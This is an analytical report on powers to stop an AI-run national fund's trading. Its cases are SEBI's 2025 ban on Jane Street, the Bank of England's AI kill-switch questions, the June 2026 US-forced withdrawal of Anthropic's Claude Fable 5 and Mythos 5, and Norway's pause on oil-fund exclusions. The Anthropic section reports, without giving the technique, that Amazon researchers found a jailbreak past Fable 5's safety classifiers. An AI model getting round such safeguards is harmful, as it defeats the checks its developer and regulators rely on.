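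According to SEBI, Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion (about $500 million) of the banks' shares and futures between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m. that day. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the shares. SEBI said these purchases supported the index, which made puts cheaper and calls more expensive. Meanwhile, Jane Street bought puts and sold calls, building a bet against the index equivalent to ₹321 billion of shares, more than seven times its purchases. From 11:49 it sold almost all the shares and futures at a loss. The index fell, and the gains on the options far exceeded that loss. SEBI put the day's profit at ₹7.35 billion, or nearly $90 million.

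SEBI reported the same pattern on 15 of the 18 expiry days it studied between January 2023 and March 2025. On the other three, and on three more days in May 2025, it alleged that Jane Street had traded heavily near the close to move the final index level. SEBI had picked most of the 18 days from a list of the firm's 30 most profitable days. It stressed that profit did not prove wrongdoing, but a sample chosen this way cannot show how often the same trades lost money.

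SEBI added up how far each of Jane Street's share purchases that morning was above or below the previous trade's price, and calculated a combined push of about 49,000 points on an index that had opened at only 46,574. The total includes every small step up, even if the next trade reversed it, so it shows that Jane Street bought aggressively but not where the index would have been without those purchases. Jane Street's switch from buying to selling while it held a far larger options position is better evidence for SEBI's case.

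### Thirty months from conduct to stop

| Date | Event | Months before the order |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Start of the period that SEBI examined | 30 |
| 17 January 2024 | Most profitable day in the study | 17½ |
| April 2024 | SEBI begins an analysis after press reports | About 15 |
| 23 July 2024 | SEBI asks the exchange to examine the trades | 11 |
| 4 February 2025 | SEBI team sees an apparent violation | 5 |
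| 6 February 2025 | The exchange sends a warning on SEBI's instructions | 5 |
| 15 May 2025 | SEBI sees very large positions again | 1½ |
| 3 July 2025 | SEBI orders the ban | 0 |

Detecting the trading and deciding what to do about it took almost all of this time. The order took effect immediately, and the National Stock Exchange passed it on to its members the same day. The first lead came from newspaper reports on a US lawsuit in which the firm accused a rival, Millennium, of using Jane Street's secret strategy for trading Indian options.

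SEBI also had reasons to hesitate. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, the exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department in December both reportedly found no proof of manipulation and recommended no further action. If those reviews were right, the order was a wrongful stop; otherwise, the reviews helped cause a missed stop. Unlike Knight's router, Jane Street's systems were doing what the firm wanted, so SEBI had to judge the purpose of the trades, which experts with the same data could disagree about.

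The February warning told Jane Street to avoid large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI called the firm's May trades a "cynical violation" of that warning. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reported in October 2026 that, according to Jane Street's lawyer, the firm had stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what counted as "large", and resumed when it got no answer. The lawyer also said that an internal SEBI report had mentioned a limit of around ₹5 billion. The options position of January 2024 was about 64 times that size, so Jane Street could hardly have thought a similar one was small. But a warning that included a figure would have left much less to argue about, and the exchange could have checked compliance automatically every day.

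### What the order froze, and what ended it

Ananth Narayan, a member of SEBI's board, signed the order without a hearing. He barred the four companies from trading and told banks, custodians and the depositories that record share ownership to block withdrawals. The companies also had to deposit ₹48.4 billion ($570 million, according to Fortune, 2025), SEBI's estimate of their unlawful gains. Banks could release any money above that amount. The companies could still close their existing derivatives positions within three months, whereas a complete block on orders would have left them unable to exit losing trades.

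SEBI feared that the money would leave India before the investigation was finished. Jane Street's foreign companies had made ₹327 billion there in the period examined. In early 2025, they held on average about ₹153 billion of Indian government bonds and ₹3 billion of shares. They were free to sell these and take the proceeds abroad.

The order had no end date, but the ban would lapse once Jane Street made the deposit. The firm paid by 14 July, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* says the ban ended on 18 July. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* gives 21 July, the date of a SEBI press release confirming that the restrictions would cease once the money was in place. The ban therefore lasted 15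 or 18 days. SEBI kept the deposit, its instruction not to manipulate prices remained in force, and the exchanges had to keep monitoring the firm.

These terms made sense as a way to secure the money. They fit less well with Narayan's other argument, that Jane Street was not a "good faith actor" and that the market could not remain at its mercy, because a deposit does not make a firm trade honestly. If the firm was as dangerous as he claimed, other investors' main protection after July was monitoring by the exchanges, and a February warning from one of them had already failed.

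A national fund that invests abroad could face an order like this from a foreign regulator. The fund's own ministers could not easily arrange such a freeze, which removes one danger, but the host government might have its own reasons to want one. A rich fund could pay the deposit and resume trading within days, while its public owners waited much longer to learn whether they would get the money back.

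### An appeal that outlasted the ban

On 3 September 2025, Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions. The ban had already ended, and the appeal asked for documents, including order records, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange and the surveillance department's report. The tribunal paused SEBI's own hearing in the case, scheduled for 15 September. In early 2026, Jane Street's lawyer asked for more time to study SEBI's response, and the tribunal postponed the appeal to late February. By then, Narayan's term had ended, so someone else will have to decide whether his provisional findings were right.

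At hearings in October 2026, SEBI's lawyers argued that Jane Street had already received more than 10 gigabytes of data and was entitled only to the material the order was based on. They said SEBI would "probably" withdraw the order if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market. Jane Street's lawyer claimed that SEBI wrote part of its analysis of the trades near the market close on 23 July 2025, almost three weeks after the order. The order published on 3 July already contained the accusation about those trades, which makes the lawyer's claim less serious.

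Tiwari (2026) reported in *Jane Street appeal* that on 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. More than 15 months after the ban, neither SEBI nor the tribunal had made a final finding on whether Jane Street manipulated the market. Both SEBI and Jane Street had contributed to the delay.

Narayan had accepted in the order that, if the investigation cleared Jane Street, the ban might have done irreparable harm. SEBI could return the deposit but could not restore the lost trading days. An appeal this slow can't protect a trader from a ban that lasts a few weeks, so the terms of the ban matter more than the appeal. On the first day, however, SEBI published its evidence and a dated account of its steps, which gave outsiders far more to check than Robinhood's customers or the LME's traders had.

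### The Bank of England's question about faulty AI

SEBI was dealing with one firm, while the Bank of England has been considering what to do if many firms' AI systems cause trouble together. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents might respond in similar ways to the same events and make a volatile market worse. Each firm could then see its own agent working normally and have no reason to use its kill switch.

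The Bank is testing simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead it to follow the herd. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". Another option she raised was building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She posed these ideas as questions and offered no working design.

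Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had put more of the responsibility on trading firms in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. He wanted firms to extensively test neural-network trading algorithms, including alongside other algorithms, and to keep the algorithms within tight risk and loss limits. But if many firms reach such limits at once, they may withdraw together, as market makers did in the flash crash.

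The Bank is also under pressure to move faster. In a January report, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for their "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The two regulators agreed in April to take further steps.

Such a stop could be designed to halt the whole market or only the faulty model. Halting only the model would be much less disruptive, but exchanges can't see which AI is behind an order. RTS 6 already requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm. The regulator would also need a list, made before the emergency, of which algorithms relied on the model. It would then have to judge within minutes that the model was at fault, whereas SEBI, with full records of one firm's trades, took months to reach even a provisional view.

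## The AI supplier's stop: the withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

The supplier of an AI model can stop every trader that relies on it by withdrawing it, without tracing any orders. The US government used this means of control in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to financial markets. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, withdrew the two newest from all customers about nine hours after a government phone call. The public version was unavailable for almost 19 days.

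### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. The classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article that also examines about 1,400 incidents of AI harm.

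Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

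The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The models were still online when that deadline passed. Anthropic received the formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours later.

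The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and this applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company's other models would not be affected. Fortune (2026) reported that these included Claude Opus 4.8.

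### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, but the company understood that the jailbreak was the cause. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But Anthropic had given her the report, and most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

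Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the procedure, and wanted Congress to set one out in a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export control bureau told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision or was required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so the Commerce Department could impose the ban alone but would normally involve them before granting an exception.

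The ban applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), while the SEC's emergency orders for the stock market expire automatically.

The legal basis was also doubtful. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but his order covered all foreigners. The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could respond that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. One company sued over the order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Perez notes that, as of early October, Congress had not passed a law on who may stop an AI model already in use.

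Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. A White House official told Axios that this quarrel had nothing to do with the June order, according to *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's part in the episode partly supports that denial, because a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic had little reason to invent a problem. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. Customers could not tell how much of the ban was about security and how much was about the quarrel.

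### A negotiated return

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

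Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including looking for and addressing security risks, according to DW. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When this happens, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

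Customers therefore got back a slightly different product. If an AI fund manager writes code to analyse markets, a weaker model might do part of its work. Unless the fund's software recorded those notices, staff might not realise that they needed to test the AI manager again.

### A stop missing from the fund's own rules

A fund's rules might give its board, its risk officer or a minister the power to stop an AI manager. If the manager runs on a rented model, the supplier and the supplier's government can stop it too, although the rules mention neither, and they may do so without knowing that the fund uses the model. The June order was about hacking, but it would also have stopped an AI manager running on Fable 5. A fund based outside the United States would have lost access even with better identity checks, because the order's definition of a foreign national included organisations incorporated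 abroad.

A supplier can also cut off one customer quietly. A few weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. For a national fund, this resembles a freeze more closely than the worldwide withdrawal does, because only one customer loses the model and there may be no published order to challenge. A minister in the fund's own country could do much the same by letting the software contract lapse and describing this as a purchasing decision.

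Norway's oil fund already depends on Claude for some of its work. In March 2026, about half of its 700 staff were building their own tools with it, mainly to gather information for decisions that people still made, according to Geo News (2026). CNA's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* reports that the fund also uses language models to check companies entering its share portfolio, and flags possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours. Losing these tools would slow research and screening, but people could still trade.

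No known report shows that the June withdrawal affected the fund. Serious disruption would be surprising, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and the older Claude models still worked. A fund that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have had far more to replace.

The episode still worried people in Norway. *KI-stansen fra USA vekker suverenitetsdebatt* (Mehammer, 2026) quotes the director of KI Norge, a national AI body, as saying it showed that the country was vulnerable. In Digi.no's *Tre krav kan gi Norge større kontroll over KI* (2026), the head of an IT consultancy's Norwegian business argued that Norway had got off lightly and might not next time, but he thought giving up American technology was neither realistic nor desirable.

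### What each remedy would cost

The right remedy depends on how much the fund loses access to. The table assumes that the fund has tested each replacement beforehand.

| Remedy | Supplier withdraws one model | Supplier cuts off the fund | US bars all its suppliers from serving the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Second US supplier | Works | Works | Fails |
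| Supplier in another country | Works | Works | Works if that country allows it |
| Model on the fund's own machines | Works | Works | Works if the fund already has a copy |
| Notice clause in the contract | Gives little time in an emergency | Helps if the supplier is free to wait | Gives little time in an emergency |
| Fallback portfolio | Works without AI | Works without AI | Works without AI |

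A second supplier has to offer a different model. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a fund that rented it from two of them would have lost access through both. A second American company would have helped in June, but the US government was also restricting the release of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A supplier in another country would make the fund less dependent on the US government but give another government a way to stop the fund.

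The fund would have to pay for both models and keep testing the spare. Two models with the same data and instructions may choose different portfolios, so an abrupt switch could set off billions of dollars of unplanned trades. To see in advance how much the models differ, the fund could have the spare make daily decisions, without carrying them out, and compare them with the real ones.

Running a model on the fund's own machines gives the strongest protection against a sudden withdrawal, because no supplier can switch it off remotely. The fund would need a copy of the weights, which some developers publish for anyone to download, and should get it before a dispute starts. The Harvard Law Review essay considers access to the weights more likely to fall under export controls than ordinary use of a model, although US rules exempt software that is already widely available.

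The fund would also need computers, engineers and its own security team, and it might have to accept a weaker model. It would also lose a safeguard, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the fund but could not withdraw the model.

A contract is cheaper but gives less protection. Anthropic had hours to comply in June, so it could not have honoured a promise of 30 days' notice. Such a clause is more useful when the supplier controls the timing, such as when it retires an old model or changes a classifier. The contract could also require the supplier to alert the fund's duty officer as soon as it receives an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Nationality checks might keep a US state pension fund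 running under a similar order, but they would not help a foreign fund.

A fallback portfolio is a simple fixed investment rule that applies while the AI manager is stopped. Norway's fund could build one from the benchmark index that the finance ministry already sets and the ministry's rule for bringing that benchmark back towards 70% shares after prices move. Norges Bank (2026), the central bank that manages the fund, values such predictable rules for the discipline they provide in uncertain times. The fund could follow them without a language model, but it would still need staff or ordinary software to place the orders.

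The main cost is the extra return that the AI would have earned. If an AI manager normally beats the index by 0.5% a year on a $1 trillion fund, a 19-day interruption would cost about $260 million. If a tenth of the fund differed from the index when the supplier withdrew the model, moving to the index would mean selling $100 billion of assets and buying $100 billion of others. At 0.1% of the value traded, that would cost $200 million, and returning to the AI's portfolio could cost the same again.

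In a short interruption, it would usually be cheaper for the fund to cancel waiting orders, keep most of its holdings and let staff reduce any position that had become dangerous. If the model stayed unavailable, the fund could move gradually towards the index. A large fund might have to move gradually anyway, since Norges Bank says the Norwegian fund's size leaves very little room to sell quickly in a crisis.

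## Norway's oil fund and the parliament that paused its exclusions

Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, is the closest existing case to a national AI fund manager. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and, according to the Norwegian government, pays for about 27% of the state budget. People still make its investment decisions, but its managers expect to hand some of them to AI agents. On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament, the Storting, voted to suspend the procedure by which the fund excluded companies on ethical grounds. The fund kept trading, but the vote raised the same problem as a trading freeze would, because outsiders had to judge whether politicians had acted for the fund or for themselves.

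### Who decides what

The Storting passes the law governing the fund and debates a government report on it every year. The Ministry of Finance writes the mandate, which sets the benchmark index and the limits on risk. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money under that mandate. Its governor chairs the executive board, and a division called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) does the buying and selling. The mandate gives the Bank the right to make investment decisions independently of the ministry (Ulltveit-Moe, Andreassen and Dahlquist, 2026, *Rapport 2025*).

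A separate Council on Ethics investigates companies in the portfolio. The Bank nominates its five members, and the ministry appoints them for four years and sets the Council's budget. Until November 2025, the Council could recommend that the Bank place a company under observation or exclude it, which meant selling its shares and not buying them back. The Bank's executive board had the final say and usually followed the advice. By March 2026, 206 companies were on the exclusion list, according to El País' *Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros* (2026).

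| Body | What it decides | How it could stop the fund's trading |
|---|---|---|
| Storting | The law and the broad principles | Pass a law, or ask the government to act |
| Ministry of Finance | The mandate and the ethical guidelines | Change the mandate |
| Norges Bank's executive board | How the Bank carries out the mandate | Instruct NBIM |
| NBIM | Individual trades | Withdraw its own orders |
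| Council on Ethics | Which companies to investigate | It has no such power |

Norway's finance minister has no ordinary authority to stop a sale by phoning the trading desk. The minister's legal route is to rewrite the Bank's instructions, which can be quick. One member of parliament recalled in the 2025 debate that the fund was ordered to leave Russia in 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine. New Zealand's law, by contrast, limits the directions that ministers may give its national fund.

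### The sales of August 2025

In August 2025, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, a US maker of construction machinery, and in five Israeli banks. The Council had advised selling the Caterpillar shares because Israel used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the occupied West Bank. The US State Department told Norway's public broadcaster that it was "very concerned" and that the decision seemed to rest on illegitimate claims. Some US senators wanted their government to withdraw visas from the fund's staff in New York. Leading Republicans also called for punitive tariffs on Norway, on top of the existing 15%, according to Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*.

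Norges Bank made most of the Israeli sales without the Council's advice. The number of Israeli companies in the fund fell from 76 at the end of 2023 to 33 by November 2025. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg told the Storting that seven of these exits followed the Council's recommendations and that the bank had decided on the rest under its general duty to manage the fund responsibly.

Stoltenberg was more worried that Caterpillar would become a "template" and that the fund would have to sell technology shares worth up to $230 billion, as Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports. A UN investigator's report in July had criticised Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's owner, over their business in Israel, and the Council was examining several technology companies.

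That figure looks like a worst case. The seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, and if shares were about 70% of a $2.1 trillion fund, its stakes in the seven were worth about $235 billion. But The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) names only three companies that the government feared having to sell: Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

### From motion to rule in three days

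The governing Labour Party tabled its motion at 8:30 a.m. on 4 November, and the vote was due at 3 p.m. the same day. The motion asked the government to suspend new recommendations and decisions on excluding companies or placing them under observation until a new ethical framework was in place. It passed by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025), and the other 67 members did not vote. Labour won with votes from the conservative opposition and against most of its usual allies on the left.

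Even some supporters disliked the haste. In the debate, recorded in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the Christian Democrats asked why no committee had examined a change to the world's largest fund. The Conservatives had proposed a full review in June, which the government had called too early. The Conservative spokesman, Henrik Asheim, said Norway was now running the fund by emergency resolution, but his party voted for the motion.

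Asheim also pointed out that the government could already change the guidelines after informing the Storting. Stoltenberg wanted a vote because earlier parliaments had endorsed the rules he was about to set aside. He therefore needed the opposition's consent for political reasons, and a less cautious minister might have gone ahead without it.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) took effect on 7 November and repealed the previous guidelines, which dated from 2014. The Council still investigates companies by the same kinds of criteria, including weapons, human rights and corruption, but it now only informs the Bank about those it identifies. The Bank can raise the matter with the company, vote against its management or sell the shares for reasons within its investment mandate. The Bank can no longer exclude a company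 under the ethical guidelines, but it can readmit one that it excluded earlier.

The public also learns less under the interim guidelines. The Council used to publish its full reasoning after the fund had sold a company's shares. Its new risk assessments stay private, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, although it still publishes any advice to readmit a company. The guidelines have no expiry date, and the ministry can amend them.

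The fund did not divest from any company on the Council's advice in the following year, according to *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The Bank's power to sell on its own initiative therefore did not replace the exclusions in practice, though nobody can know how many companies the old procedure would have removed that year.

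### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The government asked nine experts, led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, to review the framework. They delivered their report, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* ("Responsible financial management", NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026, the deadline set 11 months earlier.

The committee would keep the Council but no longer let it recommend a particular measure. The Council would assess the risk that a company was contributing to serious ethical breaches, and Norges Bank would decide whether to exclude the company or, as a shareholder, try to change its conduct. The Bank would normally try influence first, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them.

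Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. The Bank could then openly and lawfully keep a company so large that selling it would change the character of the fund. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* had objected that the pause would likewise protect a large enough company from divestment, whatever it did.

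Another proposal would allow investment in nuclear weapons producers based in allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems could then return to the portfolio. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the proposals the most serious setback to the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years.

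The Storting has not yet decided on any of the proposals, which first go to public consultation. The ministry plans to present its own version in spring 2027, and Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* gives the middle of that year as the expected date of a vote. The interim guidelines, which passed in one day, apply until then and will probably last about 20 months.

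### The case for the pause

The ministry had set the ethical guidelines with the Storting's backing, so an elected government and parliament were entitled to change them. In 2021 the Storting had unanimously affirmed that the fund had two equal ethical aims, to earn returns for present and future generations and to avoid investing in companies that contribute to serious ethical breaches. Those aims now conflicted. The same cloud computing service may serve a hospital and an army. If the fund sold its shares in every company with a military customer, it might have to drop the largest technology firms, and it would then no longer be the broad index fund that parliament had intended.

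Stoltenberg argued that politicians should not interfere with single companies, but should change the guidelines if they led to unwanted results. This is a good principle, because a private conversation with the Council about Microsoft would have left no public record, whereas he had to defend the pause in open debate and win votes from parties that had criticised his handling of the fund.

Waiting for a full review could have been expensive. If the fund had sold $230 billion of shares and bought them back under new rules a year later, trading costs of 0.1% each way would have come to about $460 million, and any rise in share prices in the meantime would have added to that. An exclusion would also have been a published accusation against some of the most powerful companies in the United States, where the fund has more than half of its assets. The fund could not have undone the political damage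 by buying the shares back.

### The case against it

The old procedure already guarded against an unwise sale, because the Council only gave advice and Norges Bank's board decided. Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) reports that Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said the technology holdings were not at risk and the decision to pause exclusions "had no root in reality". She was on the Council while it was examining these companies, but she was one of five members and could not speak for the board.

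The government could also have reviewed the rules while keeping them in force. Marie Sneve Martinussen of the left-wing Red Party told the Storting that she did not understand how anyone dared set rules aside before making new ones. In the election campaign two months earlier, ministers had said the rules worked well. Stoltenberg replied that the risk to the largest holdings had become clearer every month. That may be true, but the American protests had also come since June, and the pause protected American companies.

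He denied acting under foreign pressure. Even if he had, that would not settle the question, because only some of the threats concerned the fund. Managers who cannot get visas for New York would find it harder to run the fund, so avoiding visa refusals serves its mandate. Punitive tariffs, by contrast, would hurt Norwegian exporters and a government that has to face them at the next election. Using the fund's investment policy to avoid tariffs may be good for Norway, but it makes the fund an instrument of trade policy, which its owners say it is not.

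### A test for a politically motivated freeze

Nobody can observe a minister's motive, so a test should look at the terms of the measure. One test is to assume the minister had the worst motive and ask whether the terms would still have limited the damage. A democratic correction can pass this test because other people can still refuse it, check it and end it. The Norwegian pause gets a mixed result.

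| Question | Norway's pause |
|---|---|
| Did people outside the minister's control have to agree? | In practice yes, since the government sought a vote and needed the opposition. In law, probably not. |
| Does the measure change a general rule without singling out a company or trade? | Yes on paper, but the government justified it with a few large companies. |
| Can independent people check the stated reason? | Partly. A committee reviewed the framework, but the Council's new findings are private. |
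| Does it end on a fixed date unless someone renews it? | No. |
| Does it hold matters still in both directions? | No. The Bank can readmit companies but cannot exclude them on ethical grounds. |

On this evidence, the pause was a democratic correction with poorly designed terms. The opposition votes are the strongest evidence that it was democratic, because the Conservatives and the Progress Party had no reason to help Stoltenberg hide a mistake or keep his job. But a future government could use the same terms for worse purposes. An expiry date of 31 December 2026 would have given the committee time to report and then required the government to ask the Storting for any extension. The government could also have suspended readmissions along with exclusions.

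A freeze of the whole fund needs a stricter version of the test, because it singles out one trader by definition and therefore cannot be justified as a change to a general rule. The minister should state in the order what fault justifies the freeze and what condition would lift it. If the only stated reason is that the AI manager needs "further review", a court or parliament has nothing to check. If the review ends and the minister then finds another reason to continue the freeze, that is good evidence of an improper purpose.

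Timing is another clue, though a weak one. A freeze just before an election, or just before the fund sells shares in a politically connected company, deserves suspicion, but a real fault could appear on the same day. The order should therefore require the minister to publish what the fund was about to buy or sell, after a delay long enough that other traders can't profit from the information.

### Agents that decide while people watch

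Norway's fund does not yet need such an order for an AI. In March 2026, its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, said the fund would eventually let some agents make limited decisions while staff monitored them. He gave no date, and fund officials said the tools still made errors.

The fund already uses Claude-based research tools, which their supplier could cut off. It also uses AI to analyse when to trade, which helps reduce transaction costs, Geo News reports. Chief executive Nicolai Tangen said the fund had invested "millions of crowns" in AI and gained "billions", but he gave no verifiable breakdown. He also saw no need to rush to automate investment decisions, since the fund invests for the long term and does not compete on speed.

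A patient investor can tolerate a slower stop than Knight could. If an agent may move at most $50 million a day, a fault that staff notice after five trading days affects up to $250 million, or about 0.01% of the fund. With a limit of $5 billion a day, the same delay would affect up to $25 billion. Limiting the agent's decisions therefore matters more than watching them closely, especially if the agent is usually right and its monitors grow used to approving what it does.

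The Bank could probably introduce such agents without a vote in the Storting, since it chooses how to carry out its mandate. The Storting might not debate who can stop them until something has gone wrong, when it could have as little time as it had in November 2025. The Gjedrem committee wants the Bank to plan and rehearse its response to sudden wars. The Bank could rehearse the loss or malfunction of an AI agent in the same way, including who may stop the agent and who must be told.

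### The cost of stopping at the wrong time

Opponents of exclusions gave the Storting two estimates of the cost of leaving good investments. Tom Staahle of the Progress Party cited a newspaper's calculation that within a few months the fund had missed about 6 billion kroner (roughly $600 million) in gains on Caterpillar, plus 170 million kroner in possible dividends. Asheim said the fund would have been worth 1,140 billion kroner less, or about 5% of its value, without the seven largest companies over the previous five years. Both politicians chose their examples after the prices had risen. A fair estimate for Caterpillar would subtract whatever the fund earned on the shares it bought with the proceeds.

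A freeze during a crash could cost far more. To keep its proportion of shares steady, the fund has a rule that makes it buy more shares when their prices fall. It did so during the financial crisis of 2008–09, when many other investors were selling, and the purchases gained in value as markets recovered. If a minister had frozen the fund in the middle of the crisis, the decision would have looked prudent at the time, but the fund would have missed some of those gains.

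As a simplified example, suppose a $2 trillion fund holds 70% in shares and 30% in bonds, and share prices fall by 40% while bond prices stay the same.

| | Before the fall | After the fall | After restoring 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1,400bn | $840bn | $1,008bn |
| Bonds | $600bn | $600bn | $432bn |
| Total | $2,000bn | $1,440bn | $1,440bn |

The fund has to move $168 billion from bonds into shares. If share prices then return to their old level, a rise of two-thirds, the new shares gain $112 billion. A freeze that began before the purchases and ended after the recovery would cost the public that amount, even if the fund's existing holdings recovered fully. The actual loss would be smaller, because a fund this large would buy gradually and pay higher prices.

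The freeze could also save the fund about $34 billion if share prices fell by another 20% after the purchases would have been made and stayed there. The fund follows a rule because no one can know in advance whether a freeze will help or hurt. A minister who stops the purchases replaces that rule with a personal forecast, even if the order doesn't mention one.

A freeze that also barred the fund from moving its assets could interrupt payments to the state budget. A safer order would stop only the AI manager's choices and let staff continue the purchases and withdrawals that the fund's rules already require. This would protect the fund from any fault in the AI manager without causing the fund to miss a market recovery.

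## Emergency powers that need several approvals or lapse: American, British and New Zealand law

Norway's pause on exclusions has no expiry date, and the law probably did not require anyone outside the government to agree to it. Some other emergency powers have such safeguards. The US government needs the approval of two agencies to seize a failing financial firm, and of a court if the firm resists. Britain's Treasury can overrule the Bank of England on interest rates, but each order lasts three months at most. In New Zealand, a minister can tell the national pension fund what results the government expects, but cannot direct it to act against its commercial duty.

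### How the US government seizes a failing firm

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Title II of the Act lets the government take over a failing financial firm and wind it up outside the bankruptcy courts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, becomes the firm's receiver, which means it takes control, sells the assets and pays the creditors. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* covers the first two steps below, and the section before it covers the rest.

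1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC vote on a written recommendation, which needs two-thirds of the members then serving on each board. If the firm is a broker, the SEC votes instead of the FDIC.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and makes seven findings. The main ones are that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
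3. The Secretary notifies the firm. If its directors consent, the FDIC takes over without a court hearing.
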